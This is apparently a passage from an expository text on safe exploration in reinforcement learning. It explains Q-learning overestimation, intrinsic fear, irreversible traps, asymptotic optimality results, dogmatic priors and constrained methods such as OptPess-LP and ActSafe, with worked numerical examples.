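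At first, almost everything in the records looks rewarding, so the agent learns how to reach it. Once the agent visits a place, the bonus shrinks and the label moves towards the true reward. If that reward is low, the agent explores other places in the records. Unlike an ordinary bonus, which applies only to places the agent has already reached, this one can lead it to new places.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks, in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze, a robotic hand handles objects, or a robot arm works from camera images. In the maze and hand tasks, the agent learned almost as fast as one that had the true rewards for all the records. The gap between the two agents was larger in the tasks with images. On one large maze, the method came close to the second agent's performance with only 1% of the records. The method never succeeded when the researchers removed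 all records from around the goal, because nothing drew the agent there. Adding a bonus to the agent's own experience solved this problem.

The method could be dangerous if the records include accidents. A recorded crash has no reward attached, so it gets an optimistic label like any other unfamiliar event, which gives the agent a reason to repeat it. The label becomes less optimistic only after the agent has had a similar crash itself. To avoid this, someone would have to mark the accidents before training.

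### Optimism that nobody intended

Q-learning can overestimate values even if every estimate starts low, because it uses the highest estimate among the next state's actions as that state's value. If the estimates contain random errors, the highest one is more likely to be too high than too low.

Suppose the risky action gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state with ten actions that are all worth 0. If the agent's estimates of those ten values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, the highest estimate is about 3.1 on average. The agent then values the risky action at about 2.1 instead of −1, and prefers it to a safe action with a reward of 1. The effect of a high starting value fades with experience, but this overestimate lasts as long as the errors do. In a network, the errors can last a long time because each update can introduce new ones in other estimates.

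The usual remedy is to separate the choice of the best action from the estimate of its value. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates that are learned from different experiences. It picks the action that looks best in one set and takes that action's value from the other. The errors that made the action look good in the first set are absent from the second, so the average value in the example is 0, which is correct. If the actions differ in value, the method can underestimate the state's value because it sometimes picks an inferior action.

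*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that van Hasselt, Guez and Silver found large overestimates in DQN on Atari games and adapted the remedy to it in 2016. DQN already uses two networks, one that learns continuously and an older copy of it, called the target network, that supplies the values of later states. In their version, Double DQN, the learning network picks the action and the target network estimates its value. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Double DQN achieved about twice DQN's average score on 49 games with the same settings, and four times with tuned settings.

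But the older copy comes from the same network, so the two tend to make the same errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN still overestimates values for this reason. Its method trains two sets of estimates with separate updates, although the two networks share some layers. This reduced the overestimates further and scored higher than Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games. These scores don't measure how many harmful actions the agents avoided, but a permanent overestimate can prevent unlearning altogether, so removing it should help.

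### When a lesson fades

Shared weights can also undo what an agent has learned about a harmful action, once it has stopped taking that action.

Suppose an agent moves along a ledge, and each estimate is again the sum of a shared number and a specific one, but this time all moves to the right share one number. At the edge, the agent has learned that moving right is worth −1 and moving left is worth 0. It then stays away from the edge and learns that moving right in each of nine other places is worth 2 points more than it thought. The shared number rises by 1.8, which raises the estimate for moving right at the edge from −1 to 0.8. That is higher than the estimate for moving left, so the agent would now step off the edge, even though doing so is as harmful as before.

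Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed that DQN agents forget accidents they had learned to avoid and then repeat them. A DQN trains on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. Once the agent has avoided an accident for long enough, new experience pushes the old accidents out of the buffer. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it disappears from the buffer along with the accident.

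Keeping all past experience slows forgetting but does not prevent it. If an agent has 50 accidents early on and then trains for a million steps, accidents make up about one in 20,000 of its stored experiences. With 64 random samples per update, the agent would replay an accident about once in every 300 updates.

To demonstrate the problem, Lipton and colleagues designed a game called *Adventure Seeker*. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right and earns more reward the higher it stands. If it goes too far in either direction, it falls off and the episode ends. A good policy is to move right below a certain height and left above it. The DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but with further training it switched to moving right everywhere and started falling again. In *Cart-Pole*, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN's failure rate levelled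 off above zero.

To counter forgetting, intrinsic fear adds a second network that estimates the probability of an accident within the next few steps. After each accident, the agent stores the states that led up to it in a danger buffer, which it never empties. Earlier states from the episode go into a safe buffer. The second network always trains on equal numbers of states from both buffers, however rare accidents have become. When the agent updates an action value, it subtracts the estimated probability of an accident multiplied by a constant called the fear factor.

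In *Adventure Seeker*, all agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Results varied more across three Atari games, where Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as an accident. In *Asteroids*, the agent scored more and lost fewer lives than an ordinary DQN. In *Freeway*, it learned quickly, while the DQN never scored within the time allowed. In *Seaquest*, it scored more but lost lives about as often, perhaps because it found a way to trade lives for points.

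The method's results depend on how many steps before an accident the agent labels as dangerous. With five steps in *Cart-Pole*, some agents survived for millions of steps but others had many accidents. In the bad runs, the second network gave a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. Lipton and colleagues used 20 steps instead. They also tried replaying accidents more often to an ordinary DQN, but this did not improve its results, so they concluded that the agent needs the warning about the steps before an accident.

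When rewards lie between 0 and 1, intrinsic fear provably lowers average reward by at most the fear factor times the share of time the best policy spends in dangerous states. If that share is 1%, the limit is 0.005 with the fear factor of 0.5 from the Atari games and 0.4 with the factor of 40 from *Adventure Seeker*. The guarantee is therefore weak for a strong fear factor unless the best policy is very rarely in danger.

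Intrinsic fear prevents only repeated accidents, because its second network needs accidents to learn from. Someone also has to specify which events count as accidents. OPIQ's counts wouldn't replace intrinsic fear, because they record only how often the agent tried an action, not what happened. They are stored in a separate table, so they persist when the network forgets, and the agent gets no large bonus for returning to an action it has tried many times. But they can't stop the network's estimate of that action from rising again.

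A simpler way to preserve a lesson is to stop training. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a human overseer first blocked every catastrophic action, and later the agent was penalized for these actions but no longer blocked. It learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the catastrophe rate seemed to level off above zero. In further tests on the game *Pong*, this rate fell only when the researchers set the learning rate, the network's equivalent of a step size, to zero. However, stopping training also prevents the agent from unlearning any harmful action whose value it still overestimates.

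## Rare and irreversible harm

A risky action that rarely causes harm looks good on most trials. Suppose the safe action always gives a reward of 1, while the risky one gives 1.5 but also has a 0.001 probability of a loss of 1,000. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average. An agent that tries it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no loss, in which case it values the action at about 1.5. The first loss takes 1,000 trials on average to occur.

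No update rule can shorten that wait, because until the first disaster the agent's experience is the same as with an action that always gives a reward of 1.5. Developers who test the agent face the same difficulty. The risky action is worse than the safe one if disasters occur more than once in 2,000 trials, and developers need about 6,000 trials without a disaster to rule out such a rate with 95% confidence. If they stop after 100 good trials and release 1,000 copies that no longer learn, each making 100 choices, they can expect about 100 disasters.

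### After the first disaster

An agent with a fixed step size stops taking the risky action after one disaster. If it values the action at 1.5 and has a step size of 0.1, a single payoff of −998.5 lowers the estimate to −98.5. Any step size above 0.0005 would bring the estimate below the safe action's value of 1. The agent would react the same way if disasters happened only once in 10,000 trials, because its update depends on the size of the latest loss and hardly at all on how rare such losses are. At that rate the risky action would be worth 1.4, so the agent would have given up the better option.

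An agent that takes a plain average of its outcomes does account for how often disasters happen. If the first disaster comes within 2,000 trials, as it does in about 86% of runs, the agent stops taking the risky action. In the other runs, the good trials outweigh the disaster and the agent keeps taking the risky action.

A Bayesian agent with a confident prior needs many more disasters. Suppose its belief about the disaster rate is a Beta(1, 9999) distribution, which is equivalent to 10,000 imagined trials with one disaster among them. The agent starts with an estimated rate of one in 10,000 and gives only a 0.7% probability to rates high enough to make the action a bad choice. After *n* trials and *k* disasters, its estimate is

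(1 + *k*) / (10,000 + *n*).

The agent stops when this exceeds one in 2,000, so *k* has to exceed 4 + *n*/2,000. The agent therefore can't stop before the fifth disaster, however early the disasters come, and the number required rises by one with every 2,000 trials. If disasters come at their average frequency, *k* equals the threshold after 8,000 trials and eight disasters. When chance variation is included, the agent stops after an average of nearly nine disasters.

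The number of disasters depends heavily on how close the true rate is to the break-even rate of one in 2,000. The table again assumes that disasters occur at their average frequency.

| True disaster rate | Disasters before the agent stops | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1,500 | 16 | 24,000 |
| 1 in 1,900 | 80 | 152,000 |

The net loss of reward is roughly 4,000 points in every row, since the agent earns an extra half point on each trial between disasters. If the designer's 1,000-point penalty matches the true harm of a disaster, the last row is no worse than the second. If the true harm is greater, the agent does ten times as much harm that the penalty doesn't cover in the last row as in the second.

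### When the agent cannot recover

In the examples so far, the agent loses reward in each disaster but can carry on. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that can be permanently destroyed. It earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1% risk per trip that a passer-by destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. For a working robot, the direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually. After 23 trips, the safe route has the higher expected total.

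A robot that knew about the 1% risk and planned far enough ahead would take the safe route. It can't learn about the risk by trial and error, though, because it can't make another trip after the one that reveals the danger.

Baumann and colleagues use the example to explain ergodicity. A reward process is ergodic if the average reward over one endless run equals the average over many separate runs at a single moment. The robot's rewards on the direct route are not ergodic, because early on most robots in a large group are still earning, but each robot's own long-run average will be zero. In the classical definition, an environment is ergodic if every fixed policy eventually keeps the agent within the same set of states, wherever it started. The robot's environment isn't ergodic either, because if the robot always takes the safe route, whether it ends up working or destroyed depends on which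 it was at the start.

Rewards can be non-ergodic even when no single event is fatal. In another example from Baumann and colleagues, an agent starts with 100 points and repeatedly bets on a fair coin, winning 50% of its stake or losing 40%. Betting everything raises the expected total by 5% per round, to about 13,000 points after 100 rounds. But a win followed by a loss leaves the agent with 90% of what it had, so 50 wins and 50 losses leave it with about half a point. The high expected total comes from a few extremely lucky runs. An agent trained with proximal policy optimization, a standard learning algorithm, bet less recklessly than this but still finished with fewer points than it started with.

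Work on safe exploration often uses a looser definition of ergodicity. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, call an environment ergodic if a suitable policy can take the agent from any state to any other. Such an environment has no traps, so every mistake is recoverable.

Most guarantees rely on an assumption of this kind because very little can be proved without one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. If the agent picks one of the actions with probability *q*, it loses an average share *q* of the possible reward if that action is the bad one, and 1 − *q*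 if the other is. The agent therefore loses at least half the possible reward on average in at least one of the two cases, whatever its learning rule.

Plaut and colleagues group the ways around the problem of irreversible harm into three kinds of assumption: that errors are recoverable, that the agent already knows enough to avoid disaster, or that it can get outside help. Most theoretical work makes the first assumption. Even-Dar and Mansour required every state to be reachable from every other, and Jin and colleagues restarted the agent after each episode. A less obvious version is to judge the agent only by how well it does from its current position. By that standard, an agent permanently trapped in a state where all actions are equally bad is performing perfectly.

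### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues showed that meeting even this lenient standard is dangerous. They consider an agent that never restarts and receives rewards between 0 and 1. Its environment can be any with computable probabilities, even if the rules change over time. A policy's value is its expected future reward, weighted towards the near future and scaled to between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its value approaches with probability 1 the best value achievable from wherever it has ended up. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the shortfall, averaged over time, approaches zero.

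The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action brings the value close to 1 in the long run. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't get nearly the maximum almost all the time. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or from some point on the agent has no recognisable opportunity to cause it.

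Cohen and colleagues apply this to the agent's own destruction. They leave the meaning of destruction open, but it could mean that all later rewards are zero. An agent that is never destroyed must eventually lose every opportunity to destroy itself, and they call such an agent incapacitated. They argue that the word fits an advanced agent in the real world because it could hardly lose the ability to destroy itself without losing much of its other capacity. The word would not fit a chess program, which could never destroy itself.

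In the proof, an agent tries some course of action *n* times in a recurring situation and then never tries it again. A second computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the agent tries the action once more, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is identical in both environments, so it behaves identically and never collects that reward. Its value in the second environment stays short of the best possible value, 1, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep retrying every course of action forever.

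If one of those things has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 tries is at most 37%, and of surviving 10,000, below 0.005%. The chance of survival approaches zero as the number of tries grows.

An asymptotically optimal agent never permanently gives up a risky action. However low its estimate of the action's value falls, the next trial might lead to very high reward, and no finite amount of bad experience can rule that out. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out on a great deal.

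The theorem does not give a time by which the agent will be destroyed. The agent may try a dangerous action less and less often, so it could easily survive beyond its useful life. UCB1, the algorithm with the growing bonus, also tries every action infinitely often, but in the earlier example it took the worse action only about 108 times in a million rounds. If each of those trials had a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, it would still have about a 90% chance of surviving all million rounds.

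The theorem also doesn't directly cover simple exploration methods such as occasional random actions, which Cohen and colleagues note are asymptotically optimal only in a much narrower set of environments. But some of these methods are no safer, because an agent that acts at random one time in ten will eventually take any fatal action that stays within reach. Such an agent also has no general guarantee of good performance. A greedy agent with high starting values can stop exploring for good, but it sometimes settles on the wrong action.

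Cohen and colleagues also ran three asymptotically optimal agents, one of them based on Thompson sampling, in a grid of 10 by 10 squares. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. All three agents explored until they fell into traps. Their exploration rules made them enter unknown squares, even though they weren't overly optimistic about traps and initially gave every square a 25% chance of containing one. An agent that left its exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were did better than all three. So many traps make the grid an unusually harsh test, and the results average only 20 simulations.

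### Priors that stop exploration altogether

The theorem doesn't apply to a Bayes-optimal planner because it can decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown time, after which it gives 1 forever, and there is a 50% prior probability that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action on the first step raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward drops to about 1%. Another attempt then has a value of at most 0.46, less than the first action's 0.5, so the agent stops trying and accepts a 1% chance that it is missing twice the reward.

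The amount of exploration depends entirely on the prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how far that dependence goes for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is a useful idealisation because it gives some prior probability to every computable environment. It plans optimally under the resulting mixture, though no real computer could run it.

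Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior for any computable policy. The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. As long as the agent complies, this environment produces the same observations as the ordinary mixture, so the agent never gets evidence against it. With *ε* = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that any deviation leads to zero reward forever. The value of deviating is then less than 0.01, so the agent will follow the policy as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from it.

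Such a prior can keep the agent from ever exploring. Its extreme pessimism doesn't make the agent safe. If the policy happens to be "always take the risky action", the agent will keep taking it after repeated disasters because it is sure that every alternative is worse. On the slippery cliff, this agent would keep falling, whereas an optimistic one would at least try the long route. Leike and Hutter also show that under some prior, doing nothing is almost the best possible policy.

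The result extends beyond AIXI. Leike and Hutter note that a dogmatic prior can also trap Bayesian agents in ordinary repeated choices, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that don't include the Bayesian mixture. In the class of ergodic environments, however, an agent whose planning horizon keeps growing learns to act optimally. No environment in that class contains a hell, so belief in one can't keep the agent away from a rewarding region. An agent that cares only about its next reward also avoids the trap, because the threat of later harm doesn't affect its choices.

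Although Leike and Hutter call dogmatic priors unnatural, these priors show that being Bayes-optimal guarantees very little on its own. Forced exploration removes the dependence on the prior, but Leike and Hutter warned in 2015 that it brings back the danger. They note that BayesExp, one of the agents that later fell into the traps in the grid, has to take exploratory actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

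### Optimism over a limited set of worlds

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, take a middle course by limiting the possibilities the agent considers. In the simplest version, the agent has a finite list of deterministic candidate worlds that includes the true one. It picks the candidate in which it could earn the most reward and follows the best policy for that world. If an observation contradicts the candidate, the agent drops it and picks again.

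Each candidate can fail only once, so the agent has a limited number of surprises ahead of it. Sunehag and Hutter prove that its value comes within *ε* of the best achievable on all but

(*M* − 1) × ln[1 / (*ε*(1 − *γ*))] / (1 − *γ*)

steps, where *M* is the number of candidates and *γ* the discount factor. Here the value is the plain discounted total. For ten candidates, a discount factor of 0.9 and an *ε* of 0.1 (out of a possible total of 10), the limit is about 414 steps. An asymptotically optimal agent has to retry an action forever because some computable world always promises paradise on the next attempt. A finite list can't contain all those worlds, so Sunehag and Hutter's agent eventually stops.

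The limit grows in proportion to the number of candidate worlds, which can be enormous. Sunehag and Hutter reduce it by describing worlds as combinations of laws, so one observation can rule out a law and every world that depends on it. If a world consists of ten fixed yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 possible worlds but only 20 laws. With the same settings, the limit falls from about 47,000 steps to about 460.

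They also explain why optimism is less reckless than exploring whatever is most uncertain. Suppose one option is worth between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that explores to reduce uncertainty may try the first option because its range is wider. An optimistic agent judges each option by its best case, so it chooses the second and doesn't try the first just to find out how bad it is.

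But designers can also add optimism deliberately to overcome an agent's caution. In one of their examples, six positions form a line. The agent loses a point at each of the middle four, and the far end gives a reward of either +1 or −1. A Bayesian agent may never walk to the end to find out which. Adding a third possible world, in which the end gives a very large reward, makes the agent's average belief optimistic enough that it goes there. If the far end were a trap, the same addition would lead the agent into it.

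Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge this weakness. Their limit counts errors from the agent's current position, and they note that an agent could achieve "subsequent optimality" by destroying itself. They suggest an agent that first pessimistically rules out every action that leads to disaster in any candidate world, then chooses optimistically among the rest. This may rule out the best action, and in Heaven or Hell it would rule out both actions, leaving the agent with none.

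### Is exploration unsafe in itself?

Cohen and colleagues write that "exploration is fundamentally dangerous" and recommend that an agent leave exploration to a trusted mentor. Their theorem supports this most clearly for an agent that must do well in every computable world. An agent that is sure the laws of physics won't change tomorrow doesn't need to test whether stepping off a cliff has become harmless.

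Even an agent that doesn't consider strange worlds can take an irreversible action by mistake, because it is still uncertain about ordinary ones. Suppose it gives a 5% probability to a world in which some irreversible action is the best one. Thompson sampling takes that action on 5% of its draws, so unless other evidence lowers the probability, the agent is more likely than not to take it within 14 draws.

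A better objection is that people explore all the time without risking their lives. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish doesn't know whether it will taste good but is already quite confident, from general knowledge about restaurants, that it isn't poisonous. Only the taste is left to trial and error. An agent that explores this way must treat danger and taste as separate questions and have some way of judging the danger without eating the dish.

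Kosoy's work on traps states more exactly when this is possible. A prior is learnable if some agent's average loss over the worlds in the prior shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1 and the future matters more. This standard is stricter than asymptotic optimality because it compares the agent with the best policy from the start, so falling into a trap counts against the agent.

The Heaven or Hell prior with equal odds is not learnable, because every agent loses half the possible reward on average, however long its horizon. If a sign shows which action leads to Heaven, and reading it takes one step without reward, an agent that reads it first loses only that step's reward. This is 1% of the total value at a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.1% at 0.999. The sign therefore makes the prior learnable, even though the trap is just as harmful.

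An optimistic agent would not read the sign. It would assume that its preferred action leads to Heaven and that reading would waste a step, so in half of the worlds it would go to Hell. Thompson sampling fails in the same way, because the right action is already known in whichever world it draws. A Bayes-optimal planner reads the sign because it takes the value of information into account.

Most environments have no sign, but a sequence of safe steps may serve the same purpose. The agent can begin with actions that are safe in every world it considers possible and use what it learns to rule out some worlds. Further actions may then turn out to be safe in all the worlds that remain. The process either uncovers enough safe actions to find a good policy or gets stuck. This suggests a more selective rule than general optimism, in which the agent is optimistic where discovering an error does little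 harm and pessimistic where it does great harm. An agent following this rule could treat the 1,000-point disaster almost like a trap, because making up for one disaster takes 2,000 trials at an extra half point each.

The method depends on the agent's list of possible worlds. If the list omits the true world, an action that is safe in every listed world can still be fatal. Checking whether a given prior is learnable is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

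An agent could instead aim for a weaker goal than asymptotic optimality. One such goal is Bayes-optimality, but almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior, as the dogmatic priors show. Designers would have to choose the right prior, and they have no general test for whether a prior is right. Matching a trusted mentor is a more definite goal. Kosoy has proved, as have Plaut and colleagues, that an agent with access to a mentor can learn to do well despite traps.

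The remaining option is to keep the agent at first in an environment where it can recover from its mistakes. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents who let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck, until the child knows enough to recognise which dangers are too great to investigate. A simulator or a closed test site can do the same for an artificial agent. Plaut and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a sufficiently general agent will meet situations after its release that its training did not contain. Rare harm makes the problem worse, because an agent could complete hundreds of training trials without meeting a one-in-1,000 disaster and then meet it after release, unless the designers already know about the disaster and make it more frequent in training.

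## Hopeful about reward, cautious about safety

Many methods for safe exploration record harm as a safety cost, separate from the reward. The designer sets a limit on the cost, and the agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward within that limit. Researchers call this kind of problem a constrained Markov decision process.

On the slippery cliff, the designer could remove the 100-point penalty from the reward and instead give a fall a cost of 1 and every other outcome a cost of 0. A cost limit of 0.05 then allows an average of one fall in 20 trips. The designer no longer has to decide how many saved steps are worth a fall. If the agent has to use one route for all its trips, it must take the long one, because the edge route causes a fall on one trip in ten.

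The limit applies to a policy's average cost, so it permits some harm. A policy with a fall rate of exactly 5% causes about 50 falls in 1,000 trips without violating a limit of 0.05. A reward-seeking agent also has an incentive to take as much risk as the limit allows. If it can switch between the routes, its best policy is to take the slippery edge on half of all trips, which keeps the average cost at exactly 0.05.

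### Optimism about the cost

The agent has to estimate costs from experience, and its estimates can be optimistic or pessimistic. An agent that is optimistic about cost assumes the lowest cost that is plausible given its experience, so it treats an untried action as harmless.

Suppose the agent must settle on one route and judges each route only by its own record there. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 99% lower bound on the fall rate after *n* trips, equal to the observed rate minus 1.52/√*n*. If the agent falls at the true rate of 10%, this bound stays below 0.05 for about 920 trips. The agent therefore falls about 92 times before it concludes that the edge exceeds the limit.

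A pessimistic agent instead uses the highest plausible chance of a fall, the average plus 1.52/√*n*. It treats an untried route as certain to cause a fall, so it never takes the edge and never falls, but it would also avoid the edge if it were dry.

Several algorithms with proven limits on regret are optimistic about both reward and cost. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that the total excess cost of these algorithms can grow in proportion to √*K*, where *K* is the number of episodes. If a run is 100 times as long, the bound on total excess cost is ten times as high, but the bound on the average excess per episode is a tenth as high.

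Liu and colleagues propose an algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, that stays optimistic about cost but adds a safety margin. It is meant for designers who know that a safe policy exists and what its cost is, but don't know the policy itself. In each episode, the agent scores policies by their optimistic reward minus a weight times their optimistic cost, and picks the one with the highest score. The weight starts at zero, so the agent ignores cost in its first episode. The agent then keeps a running total of how far the estimated cost plus the margin has exceeded the limit, and gives cost more weight as this total grows. The margin starts large and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*k* in episode *k*. This makes the agent give more weight to cost early on, while it still underestimates cost.

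With this margin, the total excess has an upper bound that does not depend on the number of episodes. However, episodes below the safety limit can offset episodes above it in this total. If the limit is 1 per episode and the agent alternates between policies with constraint values of 2 and 0, the total excess never rises above 1, yet half of all episodes break the limit.

### Starting from a policy known to be safe

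OptPess-LP, from the same paper, is pessimistic about cost and aims never to use a policy that breaks the limit. The designer has to supply a policy whose average cost is known to be below the limit. For every other policy, the agent uses a deliberately high estimate of the cost of each action:

average cost so far + (1 + *HS*) √(*Z*/*N*),

where *H* is the number of steps in an episode, *S* the number of states, and *N* the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state at that step. *Z* grows slowly with the size of the task and the number of episodes.

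Before each episode, the agent finds the policies that would stay within the limit even on these high estimates and picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. At first, there may be no policy that qualifies, not even the one supplied by the designer, because the agent has little experience. The agent therefore repeats the supplied policy until its high estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between the true cost and the limit. By then, policies that differ slightly from the supplied one also qualify, and the agent can start trying them.

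The agent can try an unfamiliar action safely, in this sense, by taking it rarely. On the cliff, the long route has no risk of a fall and the limit is an average of 0.05 falls per trip, so the agent can take the edge on one trip in 20 even if it assumes that it will fall every time. If it really falls on 10% of edge trips, 1,000 trips would include 50 along the edge and about five falls. As the agent's high estimate of the fall rate comes down, it can take the edge more often. Occasional falls are acceptable for a robot that someone can pick up again, but not for one that the first fall would destroy.

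Liu and colleagues prove that the designer can choose any probability below 1, and with that probability every policy the agent uses will have a true average cost within the limit. Total regret still grows only in proportion to √*K* in long runs. The proof assumes that the number of states is finite and that every episode starts afresh.

The constants in the proof make the agent repeat the supplied policy for a very long time before it explores. Suppose a task has two states, two actions and ten steps per episode, and the supplied policy has a cost of 1 against a limit of 2. For a 95% guarantee over ten million episodes, the agent has to repeat that policy for about 4.6 million episodes before it tries anything else. If the limit were 1.5, it would need about four times as many, which is more than the whole run.

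The optimism about reward has to be even larger than the pessimism about cost. In the same example, the agent adds 21√(*Z*/*N*) to the cost of an action and 861√(*Z*/*N*) to its reward. Pessimism can exclude the best policy at first and leave only policies that partly resemble it. The reward bonus has to make one of these look at least as good as the best policy really is, or the agent might have no reason to gather the evidence that would allow the best policy to pass the cost test. A bonus of this size would cause many extra harmful trials in an agent with a single reward signal, but in OptPess-LP it affects only the choice among policies that have already passed the cost test.

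### Evidence from a safer place

If a harm is too serious to risk even rarely, the agent has to learn about the dangerous action without taking it. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) does this by having the designer specify which actions in different states have similar effects, and how far those effects can differ. The agent starts with some actions known to be safe. It uses what it learns from them to estimate the effects of similar actions elsewhere, and takes a similar action only once there is strong evidence that it is safe.

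Suppose the slippery ground beside the cliff continues into a field, where a sideways slip does no harm. The agent can learn how often it slips by practising the same walk there. If it slips on 1% of walks, it needs about 1,440 walks before its high estimate of the slip rate drops below 5% and it can move to the edge. That rises to about 5,760 walks if the designer says the slip rate may be up to two percentage points higher at the edge than in the field. If the agent slips on 10% of walks, it never moves to the edge.

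The method depends on the analogy being right. If the ground at the edge is icier than the designer allowed for, the agent's thousands of harmless walks will make it confident that a dangerous route is safe.

### Widening the safe set

Listing analogies by hand is impractical for a robot with continuous movements. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the environment is smooth, so that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. The agent learns a model that predicts where each action leads and how uncertain each prediction is. It judges a policy by the highest average cost that any plausible version of the model predicts.

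The agent begins with a safe set of policies known to stay within the limit. These policies could come from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations. The agent adds a new policy when it is similar enough to one already in the set. To test this, the agent takes the old policy's highest plausible cost, adds the largest difference that the change in behavior could make, and checks that the sum is within the limit.

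ActSafe then works in two stages. In the first, it ignores the task's reward and picks the policy in the safe set that leads to the situations where its model's predictions are most uncertain. The resulting data narrow the range of plausible models, which lowers the highest plausible costs and lets more policies into the safe set. After a fixed number of episodes, the second stage begins and the agent seeks reward. An agent that sought reward from the start might never try the policies in the safe set that would let it learn that a better policy is also safe.

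The theorem guarantees, with high probability, that every policy in both stages has an average cost within the limit. It also guarantees that the agent will eventually get close to the best policy it can reach by widening the set step by step. Some safe policies may be out of reach. For example, a robot might be able to pass an obstacle safely on either side. But if it starts with a route on the left and can change its route only a little at a time, it can't get to a route on the right without trying some that hit the obstacle.

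The designer needs to know in advance how quickly costs and movements can change from one situation to a similar one. The proof also assumes bell-shaped noise and a particular mathematical form of smoothness. A hidden patch of ice in the middle of a dry floor could violate these assumptions. Even when they hold, doubling the episode length multiplies the number of exploratory episodes the theorem requires by at least 64.

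As and colleagues first tested ActSafe on two simulated tasks, in which an agent learns to swing up a pendulum or a pole attached to a cart. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that calculates its own uncertainty and closely matches the theory. Over ten episodes of exploration, ActSafe incurred no safety costs. A version that relied on the model's average predictions did incur them, as did OPAX, which explores without regard to safety. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward than either.

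For tasks with camera images, they replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and added a penalty to the predicted cost wherever the networks disagreed. They tuned the size of this penalty by hand, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. Untrained networks also can't predict danger, so the agent collected data for 200,000 steps, 4% of its training, before they enforced the safety limit. This warm-up would have to take place somewhere that the designer could tolerate any harm.

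After the warm-up, ActSafe broke the limit much less than three other methods on three robot navigation tasks, but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. The limit was 25 units of cost per episode of 1,000 steps, so the agent could still hit obstacles without breaking it.

Caution can sometimes speed up learning. In a harder version of the cart task, where the agent earns reward only when the pole is up and the cart is near the centre, ActSafe succeeded with one million exploratory steps. OPAX failed with one million but succeeded with 1.25 million. As and colleagues explain that the safety limit kept ActSafe out of a large region that contained no reward.

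### A cautious policy that can take over

ActSafe may earn very little reward while it widens its safe set. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with ActSafe, combines the two stages in an algorithm called SOOPER, which seeks reward and information at the same time. SOOPER hands control to a cautious policy whenever the agent's own plan becomes too risky. The cautious policy can come from an imperfect simulator or from recorded data.

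Before each step, the agent adds the cost it has incurred so far in the episode to a high estimate of the cost still to come. The estimate assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy for the rest of the episode. If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the action given by the cautious policy.

Suppose the limit is 25, and later costs count as much as earlier ones. If the agent has incurred a cost of 15 and the high estimate for a shortcut is 6, the total is 21 and the agent takes the shortcut. If its cost later reaches 19 and the high estimate for a second shortcut is 7, the total is 26 and the agent switches to the cautious policy. An agent that has had no accidents so far in an episode may therefore take more risk than one that has had several.

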